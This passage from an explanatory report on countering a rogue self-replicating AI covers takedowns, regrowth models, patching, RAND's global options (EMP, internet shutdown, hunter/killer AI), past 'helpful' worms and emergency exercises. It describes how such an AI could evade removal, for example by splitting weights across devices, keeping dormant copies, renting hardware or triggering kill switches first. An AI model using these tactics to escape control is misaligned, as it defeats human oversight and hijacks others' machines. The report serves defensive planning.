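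Disconnecting a machine also leaves the AI on it. Gruetzemacher separates containment from threat neutralisation, which corresponds roughly to eradication, and warns that authorities who lift containment before neutralising the threat will be back where they started. The weights may still be on the disk, and a copy may start again when the connection returns. He also imagines an AI that splits its weights across many consumer devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the AI when reports suggest that the authorities are relaxing their measures. This thought experiment requires an AI that already has access to a great many devices. But a simpler version, in which one forgotten server holds a complete copy of the weights, seems quite likely in any large outbreak.

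Cleaning therefore has to come before reconnection, and it has to cover more than the AI's weights. Matsuoka cites Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm that compromised about 323 code packages in May 2026. It changed the settings of a coding assistant and a code editor so that they ran its password-stealing program again whenever a developer opened a session or a project folder. Deleting only the infected package would have left those settings in place. After an AI had controlled a machine, the safest course would be to rebuild the machine from a clean backup and replace every password stored on it.

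Disconnection would reach fewer copies if the AI spread to places where nobody was willing or able to act. Gruetzemacher notes that such plans assume the AI depends on infrastructure that authorities can access and control. Bulletproof hosting companies ignored complaints about botnets and might ignore complaints about an AI, although some might reconsider if they thought the AI endangered them too.

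### Arrests and seizing money

Arrests and seizures of funds work against botnet operators because the operators are people who want to stay free and be paid. Police cannot arrest an AI, and seizing funds would not have stopped the experimental worm because, as Guan and colleagues point out, each new infection cost its owner nothing. Arresting a person who had released such a worm would not stop the copies already running.

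The arrest could still be useful. The person might have the program's source code, its keys or a list of its known faults, any of which would help defenders with the other methods. The person also could not release an improved version while in custody. Kelihos returned three times before its operator was arrested, but not afterwards.

Financial measures would matter more if the AI rented some of its hardware. It would then need a way to pay, an account with the rental company and perhaps a person to pass identity checks. Investigators could trace its payments, freeze funds held at an exchange and ask the company to close the account. Renting would give the AI reliable hardware and avoid some of the detectable activity involved in breaking into computers, but it would also expose the AI to much the same measures used against criminal businesses.

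### How quickly would the copies grow back?

Defenders would almost certainly miss some copies, so the result of a takedown depends on how quickly the survivors multiply. In a simple model, the number of copies doubles at a constant interval. If defenders remove 99% of them, the survivors must multiply by 100 to restore the original number, which takes about 6.6 doublings. At one doubling a week, recovery takes about 46 days.

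In the worm experiment, the worm spread from one machine to an average of 21.4 in seven days, counting the machine where it started. That is 4.4 doublings, or one every 1.6 days. At that rate, recovery would take about 10 days. The same worm would probably grow more slowly on a network less vulnerable than the test one.

| Doubling time | Recovery after losing 90% | Recovery after losing 99% | Recovery after losing 99.9% | Daily removal that holds the number steady |
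|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 days (the worm's average) | 5 days | 10 days | 16 days | 35% |
| 7 days | 23 days | 46 days | 70 days | just under 10% |
| 30 days | 100 days | 200 days | 300 days | 2% |

Under this model, a more thorough purge delays recovery only a little longer. If the copies double weekly, removing 99.9% of them instead of 99% adds only about three weeks. To do that, defenders would have to find nine-tenths of the copies that a 99% purge missed, which are presumably the best hidden. The AI may also have learned how the defenders found its other copies.

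Defenders could instead remove copies continuously. If copies double weekly, their number grows by about 10% a day, so removing just under 10% every day holds it steady. Removing 15% a day shrinks the number by about 6% a day, which would reduce 10,000 copies to one in about 145 days. This kind of takedown would resemble the nine consecutive warrants against PlugX more than the one-day operation against Emotet.

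Constant doubling is a simplification. Guan and colleagues report that their worm's growth was roughly linear at first, then slowed as it ran out of easy targets. An AI that added three machines a day, about the worm's average, would need 330 days to get from 10 copies back to 1,000. At the doubling rate in the first row of the table, it would need about 10 days. Their network of 33 machines is too small to show which pattern would hold on the internet. Growth there might well be slow, since Air and colleagues expect an AI's main bottleneck to be finding GPU servers that it can both reach and break into.

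#### Why patching changes the growth rate

A single purge reduces the number of copies but does not change how fast each remaining copy replicates. Patching slows replication because each copy finds fewer machines it can hijack.

*Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) notes that researchers have long modelled malware as an epidemic. The key quantity is the reproduction number, the average number of new infections that each infected machine causes before someone removes the malware from it. The outbreak grows if this number is above one and dies out if it is below one. Suppose that each AI copy makes two more before defenders find it. Removing 99% of the copies in a purge leaves the reproduction number at two, so growth resumes. If owners instead fix 60% of the machines that the AI could have entered, the number falls to about 0.8, and each generation of copies is smaller than the last, even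 without such a purge.

Matsuoka works through a related example, with invented values, of hostile instructions that spread between AI agents. The infection would die out in either of two classes of agent alone, but because each class also infects the other, the combined reproduction number is 1.092, just enough for the infection to sustain itself. Isolating agents and preventing the instructions from persisting reduce it to 0.381, at which 100 infections lead to 38 in the next generation and about 15 in the one after. When a reproduction number is only slightly above one, fairly modest measures can end the spread.

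Faster removal also lowers the number, since each copy has less time to spread. The self-replication tests suggest roughly how fast removal would have to be. Qwen3.6-27B produced a working copy in a third of the runs in which it did not refuse. If a copy made one attempt an hour, it would produce a new copy every three hours on average, so defenders would have to remove the typical copy sooner than that to make the outbreak shrink. At the 9% success rate of the larger Qwen model on its second link, they would have about 11 hours. But the researchers gave the models the address of an easy target every time. If finding a suitable server took a week, defenders would have three weeks in the first case and 11 weeks in the second.

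Patching would work less well against an AI, because once a patch had closed one way in, the AI could look for another, such as a weak password or a badly configured service. Owners would have to fix most of the weaknesses on a machine to protect it. Dividing a network into segments avoids this problem, because an infected machine can then reach only a few others. Guan and colleagues recommend both measures and call their undivided network a worst case.

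Defenders could also focus patching on GPU servers. Most hijacked machines would be unable to run a capable model, so the AI would depend on the much smaller number of GPU servers to run new independent copies. Securing those servers would probably slow the AI far more than securing the same number of ordinary computers. The servers also mostly belong to organisations with technical staff, which have been easier to persuade than the home users who ignored emails about Mirai.

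#### Whether defenders could act as fast

An AI that notices a takedown may react in minutes, while defenders have to find machines, convince hosting companies to cooperate and obtain warrants. The partners in the Sality operation needed years to prepare. In the regrowth model with weekly doubling, each week of preparation doubles the number of machines defenders have to find.

Defenders can automate part of their work too. According to Axios, OpenAI overhauled its response system after the Hugging Face break-in and is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with an AI that monitors the reasoning of other AIs. Those procedures apply to OpenAI's own systems, which the company can shut down without anyone's permission. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and repair weaknesses on its owner's network before an attacker arrives. Owners could give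 such a tool full access to their machines and run it on hardware they had paid for, whereas a rogue AI would have to steal or rent both the access and the hardware.

If the hijacked machines were in many countries, the slowest steps in a takedown would probably be the ones that AI cannot speed up by itself. A program might identify a suspicious GPU server in Finland within a minute, but someone would still need the authority to switch it off. Agreements made in advance with the large cloud companies would shorten that step more than better detection would, but they would not cover machines whose owners or governments had made no such agreement.

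## What has been proposed if the AI has spread too widely for a takedown?

Removing a rogue AI machine by machine would fail if its copies multiplied faster than defenders could find and disconnect them. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research institute RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines three options for that case: nuclear explosions in space that damage electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and other AI systems that fight the rogue one. He chose them because each might reach the whole world and the United States might be able to use them alone and at short notice.

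Vermeer assumes an AI that is spreading globally, threatens an imminent catastrophe and can keep running without people to maintain it. That scenario goes far beyond the laboratory worms and the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody has tried any of the three options against an AI, so his assessment rests on engineering studies and reasoning.

### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse. The fastest part of the pulse creates a voltage in anything that conducts electricity, and long cables pick up a higher voltage than short ones. At its peak of about 50,000 volts per metre, it would put about 500 volts across a conductor one centimetre long, which could destroy small components connected to it.

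The field generally reaches peak strength on the ground only if the explosion is less than 100 km up, and then only about 100,000 square kilometres would receive more than three-quarters of that peak. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The atmosphere would also need time to recover between explosions, but he does not know how long.

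Buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field to about a tenth, so the same one-centimetre conductor would get about 50 volts inside it. According to Vermeer, such an attack would make sense only if four things were true:

1. The pulse would do enough damage to the equipment the AI depends on, even inside buildings.
2. The United States had enough suitable warheads and could deliver them to the right places.
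3. The attack would hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to survive and keep fighting it.
4. Other nuclear powers would not take it for a first strike and retaliate.

He doubts that all four could hold. Nobody can settle the first without setting off a real pulse. The third looks especially weak for an AI that runs in data centres, because the pulse might do more damage to the power grid, which hospitals and water supplies need, than to well-shielded servers. The AI could also start again from a copy of its weights on an undamaged disk once the power returned. If defenders know which data centres the AI is using, they can cut the power to those buildings instead.

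### Shutting down the internet

The goal of a global shutdown would be to stop copies of the AI from spreading and from coordinating with each other. Vermeer considers three ways to do this.

The first proposal would interfere with the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to exchange information about the addresses they can reach. If all the companies that run the internet's main long-distance networks withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and no official list of them exists. An AI might also set up new routes through smaller networks it controlled.

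Another target is the domain name system. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this directory. Nine are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. This makes the root servers easier to shut down than the long-distance networks, but the effect would be weaker. Other servers keep copies of directory entries, so it would take about a day for most lookups to fail. An AI could also bypass the directory by using numeric addresses, as Emotet did.

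Finally, governments could cut physical connections. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but satellites, connections within countries and the private cables of large technology companies would still work. Vermeer thinks a complete physical shutdown could not be done quickly enough to be useful.

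Even a successful internet shutdown would contain the AI without removing it. Copies on GPU servers would keep running and could still attack other machines on the same local network, as the experimental worm did. A shutdown would also disable most of the tools defenders have used against botnets, since bots could not reach a sinkhole or fetch an uninstaller, and owners could not download patches. Investigators would have to organise the clean-up without the internet, while hospitals, banks and emergency services also had to manage without it.

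### AI systems that fight the rogue AI

Vermeer thinks AI tools are somewhat more likely to work than the other two options, although they are highly speculative. He describes two kinds. "Digital vermin", an idea from his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would copy itself onto as many machines as possible and use up computing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would break into machines that the rogue AI had taken over and delete it.

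Digital vermin and a hunter/killer would both need to be very good at breaking into computers, including machines that the rogue AI might have secured against them. Digital vermin would ideally have a kill switch so that people could remove them afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first. A hunter/killer would have to remain under human control, and the restrictions this required might make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI. Its main advantage would be hardware, because defenders could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to take computing power wherever it could.

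### Worms that were meant to help

A hunter/killer AI would spread to strangers' computers in order to clean them. People have released simpler programs with that aim before, and the best-documented one caused a great deal of disruption.

In August 2003, a worm called Blaster spread through a flaw in Windows. About a week later, a second worm, Welchia (also called Nachi), began entering computers through the same flaw. According to a summary by OODA Loop, it tried to delete Blaster, then download and install Microsoft's patch and restart the computer. Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* reported that when too many computers on one network did this at once, the traffic could bring the network down.

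The US Navy and Marine Corps network had escaped Blaster because its antivirus software recognised the worm. But the flaw remained open because the Navy was still testing Microsoft's patch, since earlier patches had caused problems. Welchia got in and brought web services on 50,000 PCs almost to a standstill, Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reported. Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003) called this the network's first serious shutdown, but a Navy captain who helped to run the network told Route Fifty that the Navy had not shut it down. The Department of Veterans Affairs also coped well with Blaster and then suffered badly from Welchia.

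A month later, the system that checked visa applicants for criminal or terrorist histories failed worldwide for several hours. The United States could not issue visas without it, according to CBS News' *Virus Shuts Down U.S. Visa System*. *Welchia Hits State Department Computers* reports that the State Department confirmed Welchia was the cause. The worm also disabled cash machines at two financial institutions, according to Schneier's *Blaster and the Great Blackout* (2003).

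The security researcher Nicholas Weaver (2003) wrote that the Navy's troubles should be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. But in early 2004 a second version of Welchia appeared, which also removed files left by another worm, MyDoom, according to DShield's *Nachia B Worm, Microsoft XML*.

Welchia differed from the FBI's later operations, in which the FBI tested its commands before sending them and sent them only to machines that were already infected. Welchia entered any computer with the flaw, including uninfected ones whose owners had good reasons for not installing the patch yet.

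Later worms of this kind targeted routers, cameras and similar devices. Symantec's *Hajime worm battles Mirai for control of the Internet of Things* (2017) describes Hajime, which researchers discovered in October 2016. The worm, which had probably infected tens of thousands of devices, blocked four ports that other malware could use to get in. It also displayed a signed message in which its author claimed to be "just a white hat", a well-meaning hacker. But the author could run commands on every infected device and add new functions, so owners had to trust a stranger not to turn the network into an ordinary botnet. The protection also disappeared whenever a device restarted, because Hajime's changes existed only in memory.

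BrickerBot's author went further and disabled vulnerable devices so that nobody else could hijack them. According to *Deobfuscating BrickerBot* (2018), the author also wanted to press manufacturers into making safer products, but later suggested that BrickerBot's success against botnets might have made them complacent. Pascu (2017), in *BrickerBot creator retires after bricking 10 million IoT devices*, reports that BrickerBot's author claimed to have disabled more than ten million devices.

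*AntibIoTic* (2017) proposed a more careful version, a "white botnet" that would break into vulnerable devices and secure them. The paper acknowledged that this is illegal in several countries and that criminals might take over the white botnet. In response, it suggested publishing the source code so that volunteers could check and improve it.

*Ethics in rotten apples* (2023) modelled a contest between malware and a protective worm that enter devices through the same flaw. The malware captured most of the devices if owners did not secure them when prompted. A worm that needs the owner's consent therefore cannot wait long for a reply. Many owners would probably not respond, since emails to customers with Mirai infections had no observable effect.

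These cases make a hunter/killer AI look riskier than Vermeer's description suggests. Hajime's blocked ports show that a program can block the route it used to get in, so a hunter/killer might have to find a different weakness on each machine. The hunter/killer could also overload networks, as Welchia did, if every copy carried its own model of many gigabytes. Defenders could avoid this by keeping the model in their own data centres and sending out only small tools.

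The repair tool that Guan and colleagues suggest building from their worm would avoid the problem of consent, because organisations would run it on their own infrastructure. But a model that makes as many coding mistakes as the worm's did could write a patch that breaks a server, so the researchers also want automatic ways to verify patches. Such tools might have helped the Navy in 2003 by speeding up verification.

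### Between a takedown and a global shutdown

Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as dividing networks into segments or cutting power to data centres, although he thinks they would probably be critical to an overall strategy. This leaves a wide gap in scale between botnet takedowns and the options he examines. The Sality operation cut off about 15,000 computers, while a global internet shutdown would affect billions of people. An AI on 50,000 servers in 30 countries might be too much for an ordinary takedown, but it would hardly justify nuclear explosions.

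The framework that Gruetzemacher published in May 2026 covers much of this gap. It divides the measures for containing an AI that resists human control into three classes:

- **Class 0:** closer monitoring, isolating particular systems and using AI countermeasures, with disruption to no more than about one data centre.
- **Class 1:** shutting down computing clusters or cloud regions, cutting or dividing networks, and disabling autonomous robots.
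- **Class 2:** shutting down critical infrastructure such as power and production, and accepting catastrophic harm in order to prevent something worse.

Authorities would move to a higher class of measures only when the AI was doing roughly as much damage as those measures would cause. They would keep each measure in place until they verified that the threat was gone. For accidents, such as AI systems interacting too fast for people to intervene, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading during a crash.

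The hardest decision may be when to lift the restrictions. In this framework, authorities must first neutralise the AI, because even a few dormant copies could restart the outbreak once machines and networks came back online. But every extra week of searching would prolong the harm from the shutdown.

Gruetzemacher proposes that computers restart in a diagnostic "safe mode" and stay in it until inspectors have checked them. Replacing the computing and network equipment would give almost complete confidence that the AI was gone, but he thinks governments would be unlikely to do this unless the damage had been close to existential. The framework does not cover detection or verification, including how inspectors would know that no copies remained.

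He also suggests using Vermeer's hunter/killer AI mainly for neutralisation, because it could not cut a rogue AI off from power or networks quickly. But a program that spreads over a network cannot reach machines that the authorities have already disconnected, so they would have to take the tool to each site or reconnect machines in small, isolated groups.

### An exercise with an unknown attacker

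Officials might have to choose among these measures before they knew that an AI was responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that RAND ran four times, beginning in spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. About a third were current or former officials, and most of the others were analysts.

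In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had caused disruption across the country and killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

The participants' preferred response depended mainly on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they needed China's rapid help to lock down networks. A government could not easily prepare to fight China while working closely with it, so a government that guessed wrong might lose the partner it needed most.

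Participants therefore looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. The Hugging Face break-in offers some support for this approach, since the company shut the agents out before it knew which model had attacked it, although stopping the agents themselves required attribution.

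Once they knew about the AI, participants discussed counterattacks that ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. They wanted ways to shut down selected systems with the help of the companies that made them, backups for critical infrastructure, and a back channel to China. In one run they also asked for communications that the AI could not have compromised. They said the United States had neither thought through such a plan nor built the capabilities for it.

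The exercise is useful evidence about what decision-makers would want to know and have ready. The researchers wrote the AI's wide spread into the scenario, so the exercise doesn't show that an AI could spread so far.

### Which preparations does takedown experience support?

A second RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), looked at preparation more broadly and found no clear threshold at which losing control of an AI should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that governments agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it, track large computing resources, consider mandatory incident reports and protect whistleblowers at AI companies. It also recommends that developers write escalation procedures, rehearse them regularly and prepare rapid, flexible containment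 measures.

Botnet takedowns most directly support the advice about coordination. Shadowserver, for example, could pass on the records of Qakbot's victims quickly because national response teams already existed. An operation against an AI would also need contacts at cloud companies who could switch off a server at any hour. In September 2026, according to Axios, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. The channel would help with a takedown only if the officials at each end could get machines disconnected quickly.

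Some governments also have legal powers, such as Rule 41 in the United States and Germany's 2021 law on removal commands. They designed these powers for ordinary malware, and it is uncertain how far the powers would cover an AI. California's incident-reporting law fits a recommendation by Somani and colleagues, but reporting an incident does not authorise anyone to clean a stranger's computer.

Simultaneous action is harder to prepare. It was important against Emotet and Glassworm because the operators could have used any remaining channel to rebuild. Against an AI, governments and cloud companies in many countries would need to agree in advance who could set the time and what each of them would switch off. As of late 2026, no government appears to have published such a plan for removing an AI from other people's computers, though some may have secret ones.

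Welchia is also a reason to test removal tools before an emergency. Authorities could not know exactly what software a rogue AI would use, but they could practise finding and deleting the weights of widely used open models, and check that the tools left the rest of the machine working.
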